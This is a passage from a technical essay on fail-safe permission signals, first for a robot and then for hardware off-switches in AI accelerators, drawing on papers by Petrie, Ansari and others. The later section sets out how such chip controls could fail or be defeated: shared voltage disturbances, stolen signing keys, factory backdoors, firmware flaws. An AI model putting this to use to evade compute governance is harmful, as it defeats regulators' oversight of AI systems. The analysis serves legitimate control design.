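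But a single interface on the FPGA read the pendulum's angle and the cart's position, then copied each reading to both controllers. The readings and the motor commands passed through one microcontroller board and one serial cable. If the angle sensor had stuck at "upright", both controllers would have kept receiving that reading while the pendulum fell. If the microcontroller board had frozen, neither controller could have moved the cart. An FPGA card connected to a computer this way may also draw power from it, so anyone copying the layout should check whether a failed computer supply would also disable the safety controller.

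This layout is reasonable for an experiment on bad software. On the corridor robot, it would remove the interrupt and memory couplings but not solve the problem with the glass door.

### Lockstep processors

Many safety-rated chips use lockstep, the arrangement Sarraseca and colleagues built, in which a circuit compares the results of two cores. The second core receives its inputs two or three clock cycles late, and the circuit delays the first core's results by the same number of cycles so that it compares matching steps. To the rest of the chip, the pair works as a single core.

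The delay is meant to stop a clock or power disturbance from causing identical errors in both cores. Each core is at a different point in the program when the disturbance begins, so it should corrupt different data in each. The delay is too short for either core to avoid the disturbance. At 500 megahertz, two cycles last 4 nanoseconds, while a voltage dip that lasts a microsecond affects both cores for 500 cycles. In error-correcting memory, the stored data and its check digits similarly differ, so a fault that damages both is unlikely to leave them consistent with each other.

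Both cores run the same code on the same measurements, so a wrong stopping distance in the enforcer's program or a glass door in front of the lidar would still cause the same error in both.

When two cores produce different results, comparing them doesn't show which is right. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of a braking program that runs every 50 milliseconds and must reach a decision within 200 milliseconds, so it has time to discard a doubtful result and try again. The corridor robot's enforcer runs every 100 milliseconds and its permission lasts 150 milliseconds. If it discarded a result, the permission would expire and the robot would stop before the next cycle. With three cores, a majority vote could reject one wrong result, but it would fail if a shared fault made two cores wrong in the same way.

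Diverse designs go further than staggering. Engineers can use different processors, compilers or calculation methods, so that one defect is less likely to affect both channels, but they then have to develop and test two designs. Diversity gives little protection if both teams work from the same mistaken specification.

### The Chalmers emergency stop

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, describe a prototype with two different processors on one chip. They built it for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, with support from Volvo Group. Channel A runs on a Cortex-R5 processor built into the chip, and Channel B runs on a MicroBlaze processor constructed from the chip's programmable logic. The channels use separate memory and different source code. Each reads the emergency-stop button through its own input pins and computes its own stop decision.

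The two channels also check each other. Every 5 milliseconds, each sends the other a 32-bit message containing its status. If the channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, or the messages stop for that long, the receiving channel enters an error state. A separate watchdog restarts either channel if its software hangs for 50 milliseconds, and the restarted channel then waits another 100 milliseconds before it can return to normal operation.

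These times are design settings. Wen and Tan don't report a measured time from pressing the button to cutting motor power, and the prototype's outputs only light lamps, so it had no motor circuit to measure. On the corridor robot, a 30-millisecond delay would add 9 centimetres of travel at top speed before the relay and brakes began to act.

#### The fault tests

Wen and Tan disconnected each of Channel B's two inputs in turn, then used software commands to make each half of Channel B report that it was unhealthy. They report that in all four cases Channel A detected the discrepancy within one monitoring cycle and entered its error state. Faults in Channel A produced equivalent results in Channel B. In another test, they altered a checksum of the program memory after the channel had calculated it, and the channel detected the mismatch.

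Disconnecting a wire creates a real fault, but the software commands are much weaker tests. Most set the flag that a self-test would set if it found a problem. These commands show that the prototype reacts to a detected fault, but not that its self-tests would detect a damaged processor. Wen and Tan acknowledge that they did no physical fault injection beyond the bench disconnections and no environmental testing, and they list clock faults and power disturbances as future work.

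#### What the channels still share

The cross-check can't detect a fault that affects both channels in the same way. Wen and Tan's examples are a disturbance in the shared power supply, a fault common to both inputs, and a systematic error that corrupts both programs alike. The check also misses any fault that occurs after the channels decide, such as a failed output driver.

Channel B's watchdog is software triggered by a timer interrupt on Channel B's own processor. A fault that stops those interrupts would stop the watchdog too. Channel A would detect the missing messages within 30 milliseconds, but it can't restart Channel B.

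The prototype has no circuit that combines the two decisions into one stop signal. Wen and Tan suggest an OR gate, so that either channel can stop the machine. But a channel in its error state withdraws both its stop request and its "healthy" signal, so a gate connected only to the stop requests would let the machine run with both channels in error. To fail closed, the circuit must also treat a missing "healthy" signal as a stop.

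### What machinery standards require

Wen and Tan designed their prototype to ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Its 2023 edition grades safety functions from level a to level e, which has the lowest rate of dangerous failures. Wen and Tan claim level d. The standard also sorts designs into categories, and they aimed for Category 3, which requires that no single fault disable the safety function, although several undetected faults together still can. Category 4 also requires protection against accumulated faults.

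Some of the rules apply directly to a permission loop. If safety functions share hardware with other functions, the builder must show that those other functions can't block or delay the safety response, even after a failure. After a stop, the machine must stay stopped until it can restart safely. A manual reset, if there is one, may only allow a separate start command, not start the machine itself.

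ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which are more like the corridor robot.

For common-cause failures, ISO 13849-1 uses a points system, much like the checklist in IEC 61508. Category 3 requires at least 65 points. Wen and Tan give their design 80:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 15 |
| Diversity | 20 |
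| Protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | 15 |
| Analysis of common causes | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| **Total** | **80** |

The 25 points for electromagnetic interference depend on measures planned for a future product. Wen and Tan did not test the prototype for interference, and without those points it would score 55 and fail. Separation also carries little weight, since a design with none of its 15 points could still pass with exactly 65. A passing score is therefore weak evidence that two channels on one chip can survive a fault in their shared supply.

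### A permission signal that must keep changing

The simplest permission signal is a wire that the enforcer holds at 5 volts while the robot is allowed to move. If the enforcer freezes, its output pin may stay at 5 volts and signal permission indefinitely. The same can happen, whatever the enforcer does, if the wire's insulation wears through against a 5-volt cable.

The robot's builder can avoid this by making the enforcer send one short pulse after every successful check. The pulse passes through a capacitor, which blocks a steady voltage but lets changes through. It then refills a second capacitor, which slowly drains through a resistor. While the second capacitor's voltage is above a threshold, a transistor keeps a relay in the motor's power line closed. After the last pulse, the transistor switches off after

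t = RC ln(V₀/V₁).

- R is the resistance in ohms, and C is the capacitance of the second capacitor in farads.
- V₀ is its voltage just after a pulse, and V₁ is the threshold.

A 0.1-microfarad capacitor discharging from 5 volts through 1.64 million ohms reaches the 2-volt threshold in 0.164 × ln 2.5 = 0.15 seconds. This times the robot's 150-millisecond permission without a clock or program at the receiving end, so the countdown continues even if a technician halts the drive's processor or an oscillator breaks.

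The timing is less precise than a digital timer's. If the second capacitor is 20% larger than labelled, permission lasts 180 milliseconds, and at top speed the robot can travel 54 centimetres unsupervised instead of 45. If it is 40% smaller, permission lasts 90 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle, so the robot keeps stopping.

Some faults can still keep the relay closed. The transistor can fail as a short circuit or the relay's contacts can weld together, so the builder should add a second relay with its own transistor and test both regularly. Pulses can also continue after the enforcer has crashed if, for example, a timer circuit generates them. The enforcer's program therefore has to send each pulse itself after completing a check, as with a watchdog's refresh.

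#### Messages that change

If the permission travels as a message, its content can change as well. Each 32-bit message in the Chalmers prototype has four eight-bit parts: a sequence number, a pattern chosen from a table of 16 according to that number, the status flags and a checksum. A frozen transmitter that keeps repeating one message fails the sequence check. A completely scrambled message has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of having both the right checksum and pattern.

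A constant delay is harder to detect because it leaves the order intact. If a queue delays each of the robot's permissions by 300 milliseconds, the sequence numbers still rise one at a time, but the drive acts on decisions that are 300 milliseconds old. To prevent this, the drive can send the enforcer a new number in every cycle and accept only a permission that returns this number within, say, 50 milliseconds.

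The drive then needs working software and a reliable clock to check the reply, which brings back the dependence that the capacitor removed. A cautious builder could use both methods, sending coded messages to the drive and pulses to the relay, so that either could stop the robot.

### The dispute over integration

Engineers disagree about how far to separate a safety function from the computer it supervises. One argument for integration is better diagnostics. Abella and colleagues explain that a safety island with direct access to a chip's internal connections can monitor them in detail and respond almost immediately. A loosely connected island gets less information, and gets it later, sometimes too late to stop an error from spreading. Wen and Tan write that traditional separate controllers provide physical isolation but are less able to handle complex safety logic and secure communication.

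Integration also leaves fewer cables and connectors to fail. Suppose the link to a separate enforcer loses one renewal in a million, and each loss stops the robot. At ten renewals a second, a robot that works 16 hours a day sends 576,000 renewals, so a fleet of 50 would have about 29 unnecessary stops a day. The 250-millisecond permission considered earlier would almost eliminate these stops if the losses were independent, but a loose connector tends to lose several messages in a row.

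The main argument against integration, as Abella and colleagues acknowledge, is that it makes the island and the main processor depend more on each other. A closely integrated island is also harder to reuse, because it has to suit one particular chip. Abella and colleagues favour building the island as a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon in the same package as the main processor. Faults are then less likely to affect both, and the connection is still fast. However, heat in the package and the board's power supply can still affect both, and a chiplet responds more slowly than a fully integrated island.

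The two arguments are largely about different faults. An integrated monitor is better at detecting a problem that develops inside the planner's chip, such as rising memory traffic. A separate enforcer is more likely to keep working when that chip or its supply fails. The corridor robot can have both advantages if the builder keeps detailed diagnostics on the planner's chip and puts the enforcer, the expiring permission and the relay outside it. The diagnostics can then prompt an early stop, but the robot's last defence doesn't depend on them.

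### When an unnecessary stop is dangerous

A false stop mostly just delays the corridor robot, but elsewhere false stops can do more harm than the separation prevents. Suppose moving the enforcer to a separate unit prevents one injury per 1,000 years of operation but adds ten false stops a year. In a factory corridor, perhaps one false stop in a million injures someone, so the extra stops cause 10⁻⁵ injuries a year, against the 10⁻³ that the move prevents. On a motorway, if one false stop in 1,000 injures someone, the extra stops cause 10⁻² injuries a year. The separate unit would then do ten times as much harm as good, unless the vehicle could do something other than stop.

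A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault because it has no safe state to go to. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which one unit can take over from another. The test controller ran every 4 milliseconds. When a unit failed, the prototype detected the failure, started a fallback on the partner unit and restored the controller's stored values, all within 5 milliseconds.

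That is fast enough for many unstable machines. If a 30-centimetre pole with its weight at the top leans by 1 degree and nothing corrects it, the lean grows by less than a thousandth of a degree in 5 milliseconds, but reaches nearly 9 degrees after half a second. But the arrangement creates a new coupling, since the partner unit has to run the fallback as well as its own work. Engineers have to confirm that it has time for both.

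Fewer interventions would also help. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex system for a mobile robot that chooses among several backup controllers, with the aim of giving the untrusted controller more room before a backup has to take over. In a simulation that matched the design model exactly, checking one step ahead was enough for safety. The researchers used a more realistic simulation to find how far ahead the system had to predict in practice, and experiments on the robot gave a similar result. The system also restrained a controller trained by imitation learning.

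Jagtap and colleagues restart the only computer instead of adding a second one. While it restarts, the motors hold their last command. The decision module therefore accepts a command only if the machine would stay within its safety limits for one control cycle plus a complete restart, and would still be recoverable afterwards. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter by injecting faults into the applications and the operating system.

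The method is cheap, but the longer a restart takes, the fewer states the machine can survive it from, and some machines may have no such states. The method also assumes that the hardware is reliable and that the safety controller has time to run at least once after each restart. Repeated dips in the power supply could violate both assumptions. Holding the last command would also be wrong for the corridor robot, because its wheels would keep turning while the enforcer restarted.

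## Permission checks built into AI chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building permission checks into AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models in data centres. The corridor robot's last defence, by contrast, is outside the planner's chip. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would stop part of the chip unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission. Petrie intends this to let regulators or treaty partners disable stolen or diverted chips. The design is a proposal that no one has tested in a chip.

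A security block only makes the permission expire, so it is more like the robot's motor drive than its enforcer. The authority judges what the AI is doing.

### From random number to halt

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs that number with a secret key. The result is a licence that works only for that number.
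3. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuits. A public key can verify signatures but not create them, so the block holds no secret worth extracting.
4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, a stored count of permitted operations.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the essential logic it controls, such as an adder or a switch that routes data across the chip.

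The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block every day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matched an old one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

Counting operations instead of time also removes a coupling that affected the robot's drive. If the accelerator's clock stops, the countdown and the work both stop. If the clock runs at half speed, the allowance lasts twice as long but covers the same number of operations.

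The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, or about 0.5% of the die by Petrie's estimate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors barely enough once designers add protection against disturbances and information leaks. But even blocks three times as large would take up about 1.5% of the die, so the objection seems to affect the area the design needs more than its feasibility.

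### Why thousands of blocks might be independent

The case for so many blocks has three premises:

- The blocks are physically separate, so defeating one leaves the others working.
- Each block controls work the chip can't do without, so any working block can spoil an unauthorised computation.
- It is hard to defeat many blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

If all three hold, the authority has a strong advantage. Someone with an even chance of defeating each block would defeat all of 10 independent blocks about once in 1,000 attempts, and all of 100 almost never.

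Whether useful computation must pass through the blocks depends on the chip's layout. If a useful computation could avoid every block, adding more blocks elsewhere would not help. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for data and calculation.

The design places the security transistors beside the essential logic to make it difficult to damage one without the other. Ansari agrees that altering thousands of chips individually would be implausibly expensive, even for a state with a specialised laboratory. He sees a backdoor added during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states. Such a backdoor could affect every block on every chip, however far apart the blocks are.

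### The limit set by a shared event

Let p be the chance of defeating one block separately, n the number of blocks, and q the probability that one shared event makes every block permit work without a valid licence. If the blocks are otherwise independent, then

Pr(all blocks defeated) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

The last term shrinks as n grows, but q does not, so the total can never fall below q. This is the same limit as the shared term in the beta-factor model. With p at 0.5, the results are:

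| Blocks | No shared event (q = 0) | Shared event once in 1,000 attempts (q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.0010 |

After the first few dozen blocks, adding more makes almost no difference unless q also falls. Separating the blocks physically can't guarantee a low q, because they still share a piece of silicon and its power network, and a voltage droop there could reach all of them.

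But a shared event that reaches every block doesn't necessarily defeat them. Suppose a disturbance reaches all the blocks in 1 of every 100 attempts, and leaves them all permitting work in 1 of every 50 such cases. In the other 49, at least one block still withholds permission, so q is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power loss that resets every block leaves the chip without permission (it fails closed). This protection doesn't cover a disturbance too small to cause a reset.

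The blocks can also make their critical checks at random times. If 10,000 blocks spread their checks evenly over one second, a disturbance lasting a millisecond would coincide with only about ten checks. Random timing helps less against a lasting fault.

Detectors inside the blocks can clear the allowance when they sense a disturbance. If they share a design flaw, they may all miss the same event. They can also cause false alarms. If each detector gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, a chip with 10,000 detectors would average ten a year, and a data centre with 10,000 such chips would average about 270 a day. Since every block controls necessary work, a single false alarm could disrupt a chip until a new licence arrives. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects chipmakers to control the risk with the methods they use for other components.

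A disturbance that upsets thousands of blocks would probably also corrupt the calculations beside them, so it may ruin the computation it would otherwise allow. The paper has no measurements of how often this would happen, so nobody can yet estimate q reliably.

### Stolen keys and repeated mistakes

None of those protections helps if someone steals the authority's signing key. The thief could issue valid licences, and every block would accept them. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, keeping keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key could unlock only the chips in its batch.

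If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's keys, no chip could receive another licence, so the authority would need backups in several places. NVIDIA objects in *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, but using thousands of blocks doesn't answer its objection as long as they all depend on the same keys.

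A design error could also affect every block. Mixing several kinds of block on each chip addresses this, because any kind that still works can stop the work. If 9,000 blocks shared a flaw in their signature check, 1,000 blocks with a different check could still halt the chip. Petrie sketches versions that use other signature methods, and one without cryptography in which the authority proves its identity by supplying 50 randomly chosen bits of a 10,000-bit secret. All these versions would still share the power network and the factory.

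Another version replaces the random number with a counter, which the block advances by writing permanently to its memory. Each write needs a high voltage, which probably comes from a circuit that several blocks share. If that circuit fails and the counter doesn't advance, an old licence could remain valid. The block should add to its allowance only after confirming that the counter has changed.

Inspectors can examine a random sample of finished chips to detect backdoors added in the factory. In *Part III* of a report on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The test would still have to recognise the backdoor in any compromised device it sampled.

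### When licences don't arrive

All the blocks on a chip depend on a shared path for their licences. A small processor on the chip might collect the blocks' random numbers, send them off the chip and bring back the licences. This processor doesn't need to be trusted, because it can't create a valid signature. If it loses or corrupts the licences, the blocks use up their remaining allowances and halt.

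Suppose each licence covers two days of normal work, and the delivery processor fails just after a renewal. The chip works for two more days and then stops. A network failure has the same result. Either failure interrupts legitimate work but doesn't give the chip permission to continue after its licence runs out.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. As with the robot's 150-millisecond permission, a longer licence lets the chip keep working through longer interruptions, but a refusal takes longer to have an effect. Refusing to renew a licence that lasts for days could make a stolen chip useless, but it would be far too slow to stop a dangerous action already in progress.

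Because every allowance starts at zero, licence delivery also matters after a blackout. If 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each restart together, the authority has to sign a billion licences, which takes nearly three hours at 100,000 signatures a second.

The outgoing messages may also worry operators who isolate their data centres from outside networks to prevent leaks. Petrie estimates that the random numbers total about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes each, that is enough for only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

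### Licensing through firmware

An earlier proposal needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update that prevents an existing accelerator from computing without a signed licence. Each licence is valid for one chip and a fixed number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly eight days at 1.5 gigahertz.

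Before accepting a licence, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. It then counts down the cycles and halts the chip at zero. Switching the chip off discards the rest of the current licence.

The chip needs to verify its firmware, reject outdated versions and have some memory that its owner can't easily alter. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 meets these requirements. Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and, in the best case, deploy the system within a year.

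Gaining this speed means giving up some independence, because one program makes the decision for the whole chip. A flaw in that program could be enough to defeat the licence. After the manufacturer fixes the flaw, a chip may still accept the faulty version until its owner installs an update that blocks that version. The firmware can compare several usage meters and cancel the current licence if they disagree, but the program that makes the licence decision would probably make this comparison too. Petrie presents firmware licensing as a first step whose licences could later be used with stronger hardware.

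### One guarded processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the permission check in a separate processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same report, describe this guarantee processor, which monitors an accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware either reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response. In their interlock version, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through a component that the guarantee processor can monitor or control.

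A guarantee processor could enforce more detailed rules than a security block, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. Ansari notes that a single processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks provide redundancy but are harder to protect physically because they are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that the device depends less on any one of them. They also propose several tamper sensors, any one of which could trigger the enclosure's response. For countries that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor and that the device lock down if the outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor could then stop the device but couldn't grant permission by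 itself. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison. As with lockstep cores, a mistake in the shared rules would make every processor give the same wrong answer.

### Prototypes and timescales

Ansari's April 2026 review of published proposals places hardware off-switches in its "research and development" category, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that much of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system in the meantime.

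Early flexHEG hardware exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024 but says the technology isn't ready for deployment. Measuring power helps with monitoring, but it doesn't test whether thousands of permission checks would fail independently.

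Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), comes closer to testing an off-switch. He designed a circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor when it receives an authenticated message from an outside monitor. He verified the design in hardware-description code for two graphics processors, but not on a manufactured chip. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 gigahertz, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area.

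These results support the claim that a chip can check a message quickly with very little circuitry. But Forzani's circuit acts only when a message arrives, so it fails open if the monitor crashes. To test whether Petrie's blocks are independent, researchers would need to put many of them on one real chip, disturb them all in the same way, and count how many still halt at zero.
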